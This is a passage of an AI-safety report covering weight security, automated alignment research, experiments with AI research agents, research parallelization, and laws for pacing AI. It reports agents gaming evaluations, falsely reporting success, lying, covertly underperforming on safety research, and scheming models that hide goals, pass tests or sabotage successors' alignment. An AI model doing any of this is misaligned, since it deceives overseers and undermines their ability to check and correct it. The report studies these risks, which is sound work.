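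Protecting the weights is worthwhile even if ideas leak. Leaked ideas shorten a developer's lead, but a competitor still has to find the chips, gather the data and train a model, which takes time and money. Someone who steals the weights can start using the model almost at once, which can end the lead in a day. They may also be able to work out some of the methods from the weights. For these reasons, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable protection of the weights as part of protecting ideas, and accept that a company might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its ideas.

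They think a company that might later want the higher security levels for its ideas should plan the slow parts now, even if full use is years away. These include buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, which are also among the slowest items in the SL5 draft. Starting them early would serve both purposes, and the company could decide later how far to restrict what its researchers tell one another.

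## What has to be true before AI systems can be trusted with alignment research?

Strong security can keep a model inside the company that built it, but the company still has to decide how far to trust the model's work. That decision matters because most published plans leave much of the remaining alignment research to AI systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *AI for AI safety* that some AI companies have made automating this research a central part of their safety work.

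### The apparent circle

The plan to use AI systems for alignment research looks circular. Developers need the research because they do not yet know how to build advanced AI that they can trust, but to have an AI do it, they must first trust that AI.

Using AI for alignment research isn't circular if the AI doing the research is different from the one that needs aligning. Developers ultimately want to align superintelligence, and a much weaker system might be able to work out how. In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to try this. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and have it solve the rest of the alignment problem.

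Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) uses "alignment MVP", a term from Leike based on the business phrase "minimum viable product", for an AI system that safely does all the mental work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify. If people could build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they could therefore also build an alignment MVP, which would speed up the rest of the work. They might be able to build an alignment MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence alone.

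People could keep reviewing an alignment MVP's research and step in when they find a problem. Building one therefore does not imply a handoff, and people would need to trust it less than a system that nobody checks.

### A chain of models

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the way out of the circle as a sequence of models, drawing on proposals by Carlsmith, Leike and the safety researcher Joshua Clymer. Many copies of an initial system, Agent 0, work with human researchers to align a slightly stronger Agent 1. If the evidence is good enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which then helps align Agent 2. The hope is that if each increase in ability is small, Agent N will always be able to align Agent N+1.

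Each round of research produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

The overall safety assessment of Agent N+1 has to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that of all the models assessed as having a 95% chance of not scheming, about 95% are not scheming. The assessment could be a safety case, a risk report or an expert's judgement. If Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment also has to estimate whether people can judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

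Small risks add up along a chain of steps. As an illustration, if each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%.

Bowkis and colleagues also require that Agent 0, the first in the chain, is not scheming, though it may have lesser faults such as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). No earlier agent can supply evidence about Agent 0, so people have to rule out scheming by other means. If they are wrong, Agent 0 could sabotage the research on Agent 1, on which every later assessment would rest.

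Today's models may not meet even this first requirement. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) notes that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. The cause may be innocent, such as too little training on this kind of work, but a developer would have to find it before using the model as Agent 0.

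*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes one way to test whether a model does worse work when the research concerns AI safety. Evaluators ask the model to act as a research assistant inside an AI company and help with research tasks. In some versions the research serves AI safety, and in others it serves an ordinary goal such as better performance in mathematics. In some, the model also learns that the company may replace it. If the model does worse work only when the research concerns safety, the purpose of the research is probably the reason. The comparison works only if the model does not recognise the scenario as a test.

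### Starting with research that people can check

Carlsmith's hopeful case depends on the order in which developers automate different kinds of research. He distinguishes three kinds by how people judge the results. For some problems, they only need to see whether a number went up. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether a hypothesis fits the data. In conceptual research, as in philosophy, they can do little except reason about the results, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

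Carlsmith argues that a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people are fairly good at judging. Developers could therefore automate this part first and produce a huge amount of it. They would use the results to get better at judging AI research, understanding how training carries over to new tasks, and detecting scheming. With these improvements, they could then automate the conceptual part.

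Scheming would complicate this plan, because a scheming AI could do bad research on purpose or hold back good ideas. Carlsmith sees three ways to proceed. Scheming may not arise in the models that developers want to use. If it does, developers may be able to detect or prevent it, or they may be able to get good research safely out of a scheming model. He finds this last option frightening, and it would require very strong methods for checking the work.

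*Can we safely automate alignment research* gives a reason for some optimism, which is that companies will want to automate other work that is hard to evaluate and so will spend heavily on the problem. A reader's comment on it argues that capabilities research may still always be easier to automate. People can measure progress in capabilities through revenue or industrial output, and can usually recover from a failed attempt, but they can evaluate alignment only through their own fallible judgement. If the comment is right, AI labour would reduce the time available for safety work faster than it reduced the time that work takes.

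Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls that researchers had reason to fear what heavy reinforcement learning would do to models, and that early results were worrying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often gamed its coding tests, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. But he thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. In *Jan Leike*, the blogger Scott Alexander summarises the argument by saying that developers are doing fairly well at aligning existing models, and that if they can become really confident in one that is not quite superintelligent, it could do thousands of researcher-years of alignment work in a few months.

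This argument requires only one model that people have good reason to trust, but trust in the latest model does not carry over to the next, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Leike himself stressing that a solvable problem still takes work to solve.

### Experiments on problems with a score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an Anthropic experiment with nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

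gap recovered = (method's result − weak model's result) / (best result − weak model's result).

Here, the best result is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% right, the best result is 80%, and a new method gets 75%, the method recovers three-quarters of the gap between the weak model and the best result.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

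The comparison favors the agents, because they could submit as many solutions as they liked and keep whichever scored best. Their top idea also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another successful idea failed on coding. The researchers then adapted one of the better ideas to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems. The model's score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

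The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the mathematics problems, for example, they found that the most common answer was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything from the weak model. When the researchers closed loopholes, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from finding and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without cheating.

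A larger experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again.

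For each fault, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the agents closed. The share ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten faults, the leading method also helped on a test the agents had never seen.

The researchers also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not try out and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

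An automated monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. But the monitor and the agents were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed kinds of cheating that the agents wouldn't have recognised either.

Another part of the study is the closest test yet of a link in the chain of agents. Claude Sonnet 5 had to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet's best set contained only about 2,400 examples, whereas published recipes for open models use hundreds of thousands or more.

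This is encouraging evidence about an easy step. The early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve the score on the same automated audit that decided the result. The researchers did not test whether the gains would survive further training on other tasks. The ten faults also did not include scheming, which is the main concern of an overall safety assessment. A second version of the paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

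### Experiments on open questions

AI agents did much worse when there was no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional computing credit, and full web access. The researchers who had originally spent months on these questions then reviewed the results.

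The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They spent less than half their budgets. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the authors later raised, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol.

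The study covers only two papers, neither chosen as a test of alignment research, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. Stronger models have also come out since August. Still, the results suggest why success on problems with a score may be weak evidence of skill at conceptual research. The agents lacked the judgement to see when a question was settled or an approach had failed.

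*Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that people are still pivotal when agents create benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas. It also introduces a test that shows current research agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks. People therefore cannot yet leave designing evaluations and spotting cheating to agents, and these jobs become the bottleneck once agents can do the rest.

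### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if Agent 0 is not scheming and can do all the research, it could lead people to deploy a dangerous model that they sincerely believe is safe. The research staff wouldn't know that they had failed, whereas they would at least know it if they had found no way to align the next model.

The danger comes from "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", Bowkis and colleagues' term for tasks that have no clear criterion of success and that people tend to judge wrongly. One such task is deciding what an experiment implies about how a model will behave in real use. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so researchers measure something related, such as honesty in a simulated conversation, and judge how much they can infer from it.

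Another difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that Agent 1 is scheming, and ten research papers each double the odds that it is not (these figures are invented). If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers therefore provide no evidence. The chance of scheming is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. That is roughly fifty times higher, even if no paper contains a mistake of its own. A hundred more papers using the same theory would barely reduce it.

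Human researchers also face both problems. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors may be harder to find when AI does the research.

The first is that developers train models partly on human approval. Suppose a body of research contains 20 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Training for approval removes the obvious errors, because reviewers object to them, and leaves the subtle ones. Reviewers miss no more errors than before, but they lose a warning sign because the research now looks flawless. This training becomes more dangerous if models learn that convincing wrong answers also earn approval. Current models give some reason to worry about this. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch most such behaviour fairly easily.

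AI systems may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is a test for scheming. Once somebody has noticed this kind of mistake, a simple rule prevents it, so the problem should shrink with experience. The cheating in the experiment by Wen and colleagues was also unexpected, though the researchers did find it afterwards. However, because AI systems differ from people, AI reviewers may notice errors that human researchers overlook.

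Copies of one model are likely to share its mistakes, and the evidence for this is stronger. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. In the later experiment, Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods against sycophancy followed the same basic approach. Human researchers also follow fashions, but they are not copies of one another. Assigning each agent a different direction kept the ideas varied in the first experiment. But agents that explore different ideas still share the same training, so their research may be less independent than it looks.

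The fourth reason is volume. More research contains more errors and more hidden connections between results, and reviewers in a hurry will miss more of them. This is the easiest of the five to avoid, at least in principle, because a company can decide to produce only as much research as its staff can check. An agent could also pick out the most important papers for people to read, but the readers would then rely on the agent's judgement of what matters. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of work into a few new experiments that people can examine properly.

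The last and most speculative reason is that a method for aligning superintelligence may depend on arguments people cannot follow. Wen and colleagues found it much quicker to understand and verify their agents' ideas than to come up with their own, though they expect this to change if developers reward only results. A company that refused to act on any argument its staff could not understand might end up with no solution, but it would know that it had none.

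Science usually survives mistakes because later work exposes them. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the ether, an idea physicists abandoned after new experiments and the theory of relativity. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot rely on this process, because a company might deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error. Their argument applies fully only to models that can do irreversible damage. With weaker models, developers can learn how accurate their assessments are by comparing them with what happens in use. What they learn may not hold for stronger models, which are harder to assess.

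If people cannot correct the errors later, agents have to make these judgements well the first time. There are two main ideas for training them to do so. Developers could train an agent on tasks that people can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also becomes good at designing new tests. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, neither will the ones the agent learns to design. Or developers could break a hard judgement into easier parts. Some of these parts will still require judgement, and combining them brings back the problem of shared assumptions. Both approaches are still open research problems, so nobody can reliably estimate how long either will take.

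### The conditions for handoff

While people review the research, they have some chance of catching its errors, but after they hand it off to AI systems, they no longer check most of it. The draft alignment roadmap for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* therefore sets stricter conditions for a handoff than for using AI as a supervised researcher. The systems must not be scheming, they must be competent at conceptual work that is hard to check, and the tests of their behaviour must represent real use.

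A model must first be free of scheming, because otherwise its test results mean very little. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. A model with no hidden goals passes a set of tests 95% of the time, while a scheming model that recognises the tests and wants to look safe might pass 99% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is scheming rises slightly, to about 21%. If a scheming model could not recognise the tests and passed only half the time, a pass would cut the chance to about 12%. Improving the model until it passes does not solve the problem, since a scheming model may only learn to hide its goals better.

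Work on the second condition can start before the first is met. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* recommends building and using behavioural tests in parallel with work on scheming, because the models may turn out not to be scheming, and some of the results will probably be useful even if they are. Scheming therefore has to be ruled out before anyone relies on the tests, but not before they are built. If clear evidence of scheming appears, most of the effort should shift to eliminating it.

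Behavioural tests can mislead even when a model is not scheming. An outsider could corrupt the training data, or take over the model with malicious inputs after it has passed. The security measures that take longest to put in place are therefore also prerequisites for trusting these tests.

A scheming model is unlikely to reveal itself, so the roadmap relies mostly on indirect ways of studying scheming. Researchers can look for models that have begun to scheme in realistic training and study any they catch. They can train a model to imitate a schemer, though methods that work on the imitation may fail on a real schemer. They can study a harmless behaviour with a similar structure, such as a model expressing conservative views only when it is confident that the user is conservative. They can also use methods they have good independent reason to expect to work, such as a reliable way of reading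 what a model is thinking.

The discussion of *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Clymer's 2025 post, contains a fairly hopeful view of detecting scheming. A scheming model might plan to do six months of honest work and betray people only when it gets to build its successor, and researchers might be able to detect it thinking about that plan. According to the discussion, this should be easier than ensuring that an AI still behaves well in circumstances very different from its training. Detection is less promising if models reveal less in their written reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra does. Until developers can rule out scheming, they have to limit and check the work of models they do not trust.

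A commenter on *The Checklist* notes that even an AI that is not scheming may be unfit to take over alignment research, but expects ruling out serious misalignment to be the hardest part. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems should match top human experts in safety research, strategy and judgement, and work as seriously as those experts would. They must also stay aligned through the equivalent of decades of work.

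This is hard to test because conceptual questions have no answer key. Evaluators can use research that experts have finished but not published, as Kirgis and colleagues did, or remove an idea from a model's training data and see whether the model can rediscover it. The evidence from August suggests that models at that time were not close to this standard.

The first AI systems to take over alignment research do not need to be perfect if they make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves. Redwood Research calls the range of starting points from which this happens the "Basin of Good Deference". If the chance of failure is 5% at the first step and halves at every step after that, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90% of the time, compared with 60% if the chance of failure stays at 5%.

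Redwood Research tentatively puts the chance of success above 90% if the AI systems are good enough at the start and have about a month's lead over competitors. This estimate excludes the risk of a bad start, the main subject of this section. Redwood also acknowledges that nobody knows how easily developers could reach such a basin, or whether it exists at all.

### What each side would accept

The disagreement is partly about how much of the research to delegate, since a supervised assistant has to meet a lower standard than an AI system that takes charge of the work.

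| View | Minimum prerequisite | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Bowkis and colleagues, early stage | Confirmation that the first agent is not scheming | Agents do experiments while people make the main judgements |
| Bowkis and colleagues, later stage | Agents that reliably get hard-to-supervise tasks right the first time | Agents judge the evidence and write safety assessments |
| Carlsmith | Adequate ways to evaluate the research, and an answer to scheming | Research at the level of top experts, with or without human supervision |
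| Leike, as Alexander summarises him | Real confidence in the alignment of an existing model | Thousands of researcher-years of alignment work |
| Redwood Research | No scheming, and a best guess that handing over is safer than the alternatives | Full handoff |

Almost everyone wants a way to deal with scheming before relying on AI systems for alignment research. The main exception is Carlsmith's third option, getting good work out of a model that is scheming, and he would rather not depend on it.

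They differ more over what counts as safe enough. Bowkis and colleagues want a calibrated assessment that shows low risk. Redwood Research would compare the risk with that of not handing over, and accepts that a company running out of time might have to go ahead when the risk is very high. Suppose a handoff carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while keeping people in charge carries a 35% risk because a careless competitor is about to catch up. The handoff is less risky, but a 20% risk is not low by any ordinary standard.

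A company that uses the comparison has to estimate both risks and may be tempted to exaggerate the danger from its competitors. The answer also depends on how much time the company has. If governments slowed the competitor down and the risk of keeping people in charge fell to 10%, the company should wait, even though its AI had not changed.

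## Can more researchers or more AI labour shorten the path?

A company that trusts its AI systems with research can run thousands of copies of them at once. How much time this saves depends on whether the work is divisible or sequential. Reading records of a model's conversations is divisible, so if one person can read 50 in a day, 100 people can read 5,000. Training runs are sequential when a researcher has to see the result of one before designing the next, and hiring 99 colleagues would not help that researcher finish any sooner. Extra labour brings safe deployment nearer only if it goes to a bottleneck where the work is divisible.

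### A thousand years of research

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the difference between research that can be done in parallel and research that can't in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help.

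Forty people could finish everything in 25 years. Four would each take one long piece, and the other 36 would complete five short pieces each, or 180 in all. With 184 people, the short pieces would be finished after five years, but the long ones would still take 25, so adding more people could not bring the total below that.

If AGI is 26 years away, the long pieces have one year of slack. Research that brings AGI forward by two years makes them a year late, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work. Soares used this example to argue that research advancing both AI capabilities and alignment usually does more harm than good, because it reduces the time available for sequential work in exchange for progress on divisible work, which was not the bottleneck. He was responding to the common defence that such research does good on balance if it helps alignment more than capabilities.

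The figures are only an illustration, and Soares said his real view was more complicated. He expected research based on observing existing models to be fairly easy to divide, since many people can observe at once. He expected work that needs new concepts to be sequential, and compared it to Einstein's development of general relativity. He added that progress in some fields had to wait for a new generation that did not frame the problem as its teachers had.

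Several readers disagreed. One applied the same model to building AGI, which must also have divisible and sequential parts. If safety researchers speed up only the divisible part, they hardly bring AGI closer. The objection is strong if AGI still requires a series of new ideas and weak if it mostly requires more computing power and engineering.

Another reader pointed out that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering work can be split effectively among many people, as the rapid progress of technology in wartime suggests. A defender of the post answered that alignment was not yet an engineering problem, and that large teams would become useful once somebody had worked out what a solution might look like. A third reader doubted that anyone needed a complete theory in advance, since methods good enough for current models might let those models help align the next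 ones.

It is also hard to tell beforehand which research is sequential. One reply to *A note about differential technological development* warned that when the arguments can support any conclusion, researchers will tend to conclude that their own work does good.

### Would faster progress do harm?

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had taken a different view in a podcast by Wiblin and Harris (2019), *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*. When Wiblin asked what would happen if all AI work, including safety research, went 20% faster, Christiano thought it "doesn't matter that much from an alignment perspective", because everything would just happen sooner. He cared more about research that changes the order of events.

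In Soares's example, a 20% faster pace would bring AGI forward from year 26 to about year 21.7. If the long pieces also went 20% faster, they would finish in year 20.8, most of a year before AGI. If they could not speed up, they would finish 3.3 years after it. Christiano's answer therefore depends on whether safety research can speed up too. Bensinger (2019), in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*, disagreed with Christiano and would see a general speed-up as bad news.

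Christiano also saw a possible benefit in faster progress. If companies invest heavily only once AI can clearly replace a lot of human labour, progress will be sudden. If they are already using most of the available computing power by then, later progress will be steadier, leaving more time between when alignment problems first become obvious and when they become catastrophic.

In 2023, he roughly estimated that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because other parts of the process, such as building up investment, also take time. He also thought that a year of safety work close to the danger is worth more than a year now. If the later year is worth twice as much, the gain and the loss cancel out. But by then he thought faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

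On Christiano's figures, a two-year acceleration would move Soares's deadline from year 26 to year 25, so the long pieces would finish just in time. But if those pieces can start today, a late year helps them no more than an early one, because late years are more valuable only to research that needs to study an advanced model.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for how much a partial speed-up helps. It is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

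overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI makes 90% of a project ten times faster. That part now takes 9% of the original time and the rest takes 10%, so the whole project takes 19% of the original time, making it about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the remaining 10% would take as long as before, so the project could never be more than ten times faster.

The slow part becomes more important as the rest speeds up. If AI does its 90% of the work a hundred times faster, the project runs 9.2 times faster. Doubling the AI's speed again raises that to only 9.6 times, whereas halving the time the slow part takes raises it to 16.9. A company with plenty of AI labour may therefore gain more by simplifying an approval process than by buying more chips.

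The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests one way to model a growing AI workforce, which is to assume that it takes on the most divisible tasks first, so that each further task is harder to divide. If so, forecasters who extend the early gains in a straight line would overestimate later gains.

### How many researchers can work at once

Economists who model automated research usually assume that adding researchers always speeds it up, even if each one adds less than the last. Trammell (2026), head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times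 over.

He calls whatever lets people or AI systems divide up research "parallelization technology". An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, because engineers could test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. Useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing their work. If a company could coordinate only 1,000 agents, for example, running 10,000 would gain it nothing until it improved its methods.

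Trammell considers three cases for how quickly parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual forecasts of runaway progress stand. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, runaway progress still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. He says researchers have hardly studied which case applies, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem to see when they begin to duplicate one another's work.

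*AgentRxiv* (2025) offers a small piece of evidence that more AI labour can save time, though at a lower return per dollar. Three automated laboratories working in parallel reached their performance milestones sooner than one working alone, but together they cost about $280 instead of $92, and some of their work was redundant.

Coordination may be easier for AI systems than for people. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. But they also share the same biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

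Extra researchers can also make separate attempts at a problem that nobody knows how to divide. If each of 100 independent teams has a 1% chance of finding the right concept, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. A hundred copies of one model are not independent, so a mix of people and different models would probably do better.

Speed is another advantage of AI labour that Soares's example leaves out. If an AI system could do conceptual research as well as the best people and think ten times as fast, it could do 25 years of purely mental work in two and a half. Soares expected at most a handful of years between the first AGI and the point of greatest danger, so a long piece of research might still fit in that time. But the system would have to be trustworthy, and the research could not depend on slow experiments.

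### Choosing experiments well

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, which shortens a sequence that extra staff could not shorten. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while the same separate coding agent carried them out in every attempt. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single advanced chip, within 120 hours overall.

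Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt as the standard. They then calculated

multiplier = chip time the expert needed for a given score / chip time the model needed for the same score.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Because each attempt ran one experiment at a time, the multiplier measures a saving in sequential time. If the same multiplier held elsewhere, a series of experiments that took an expert 23 weeks would take the model 10. A company with 2.3 times as many chips could not count on the same saving, because it could run more experiments at once but would still have to wait for each round to finish.

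The multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas before then it doubled every 14 months. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months. Models are therefore getting much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their final lead over the expert is growing more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in a sample of 540 solutions from 18 models and in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. They found no major component that was new to the research literature. The human experts did no better, as 92% of their solutions used or combined published methods and the other 8% modified one. The tasks may have rewarded careful tuning. Either way, the study provides no evidence that models can supply the new concepts Soares thought alignment needs.

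Another way to save time is to predict a result well enough to skip the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030.

### When there is no score

Each TasteVal task has a score that the model can check as it works. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison favoured the experts, who had been able to see their scores. Still, the result suggests that some of the advantage depends on having a clear measure of success.

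Much safety research has no such measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time on 92 pairs, only narrowly better than guessing, and no other model was clearly better than chance. The estimated figure for human experts was 77%.

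Even that figure applies only to pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Baig and colleagues found that before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If experts disagree this much about what is worth doing, developers have no reliable score for training models to choose, and would struggle to tell whether a model had become better at it than people.

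In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness outside safety research. They gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on specific approaches. This comparison measures similarity to human research better than it measures quality, since an unusual proposal may be a good one.

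Cheap AI labour makes it less important to choose the right proposal, because agents can pursue both when nobody knows which is better. But somebody still has to decide which results to believe. The strongest human experts in TasteVal began by measuring how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. In safety research, failing to repeat experiments could lead a company to adopt a safeguard that only appeared to work.

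The TasteVal gains therefore probably carry over to safety work with a clear score, such as reducing a known fault, and much less to deciding what a test implies about a future model. This difference can reduce the time to spare before a dangerous ability arrives, even while safety research speeds up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ability is 24 months away and its safeguard needs 20 months, so the safeguard would be ready 4 months early. If AI doubles the speed of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, the ability arrives in month 12 and the safeguard in month 13.3, about a month too late.

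Limits on AI labour slow capability research too. In the economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth slows if the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, because people become the limiting factor. Large training runs also take a long time, and their steps must happen in sequence. If capability research runs into such limits before safety research does, safety research gains time.

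### Waits that AI labour cannot remove

AI labour can shorten coding a great deal and experiments somewhat. It shortens construction less, because better designs and quicker paperwork do not make concrete set faster or a chip factory deliver sooner. An AI system can draft a bill in minutes, but legislators still have to negotiate it, hold hearings and vote, and companies need time to comply. The effect on human checking falls in between, because AI can point reviewers to the weakest parts of a result but can also produce far more results for them to review.

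The hypothetical project below has four steps, which its developer does one after another. In it, coding becomes ten times faster and experiments become 2.3 times faster (the TasteVal multiplier).

| Step | Months without AI labour | Months with AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | 0.6 |
| Experiments | 8 | 3.5 |
| Human checking | 4 | 4 |
| Construction | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 20.1 |

The project finishes about ten months sooner, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding and experiments took no time, the project would still take 16 months.

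The developer could save more time by changing the order of the steps. If construction can begin at the start, alongside the other three steps, the project takes 18 months even without AI labour, because the research and checking take 18 months and construction takes only 12. This works only if the developer knows early what kind of building it needs, since a change of design could mean rebuilding.

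With both the early start and AI labour, research and checking take 8.1 months and the project takes 12. Construction is now the bottleneck, so adding agents or human reviewers would not shorten the project. In the original order, with construction last, doubling the number of human reviewers could save two months.

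## Which laws and agreements have to be in place, and by when?

AI labour speeds up the making of laws and treaties less than it speeds up most other steps. Some safety measures still need them, because a company controls only its own models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy reflects this limit and since February has listed the company's own plans separately from its recommendations to the whole industry. Amodei's November essay on pacing AI also separates principles for legislation from Anthropic's voluntary actions.

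One company can do little alone to reduce the overall risk, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose five developers each run a 4% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%. If one company eliminated its own risk, that chance would fall to 15%, whereas a law that halved the risk at all five would bring it below 10%.

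Other steps require powers that only governments have. A company cannot inspect a competitor's data centre, trace chips abroad or negotiate with the Chinese government, and competition law may forbid it from even agreeing with its rivals on a common pace.

### The order of steps in a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers should slow capability gains so that work on the risks could catch up. Leaders of other AI companies made similar calls. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier developers signed a statement asking for tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

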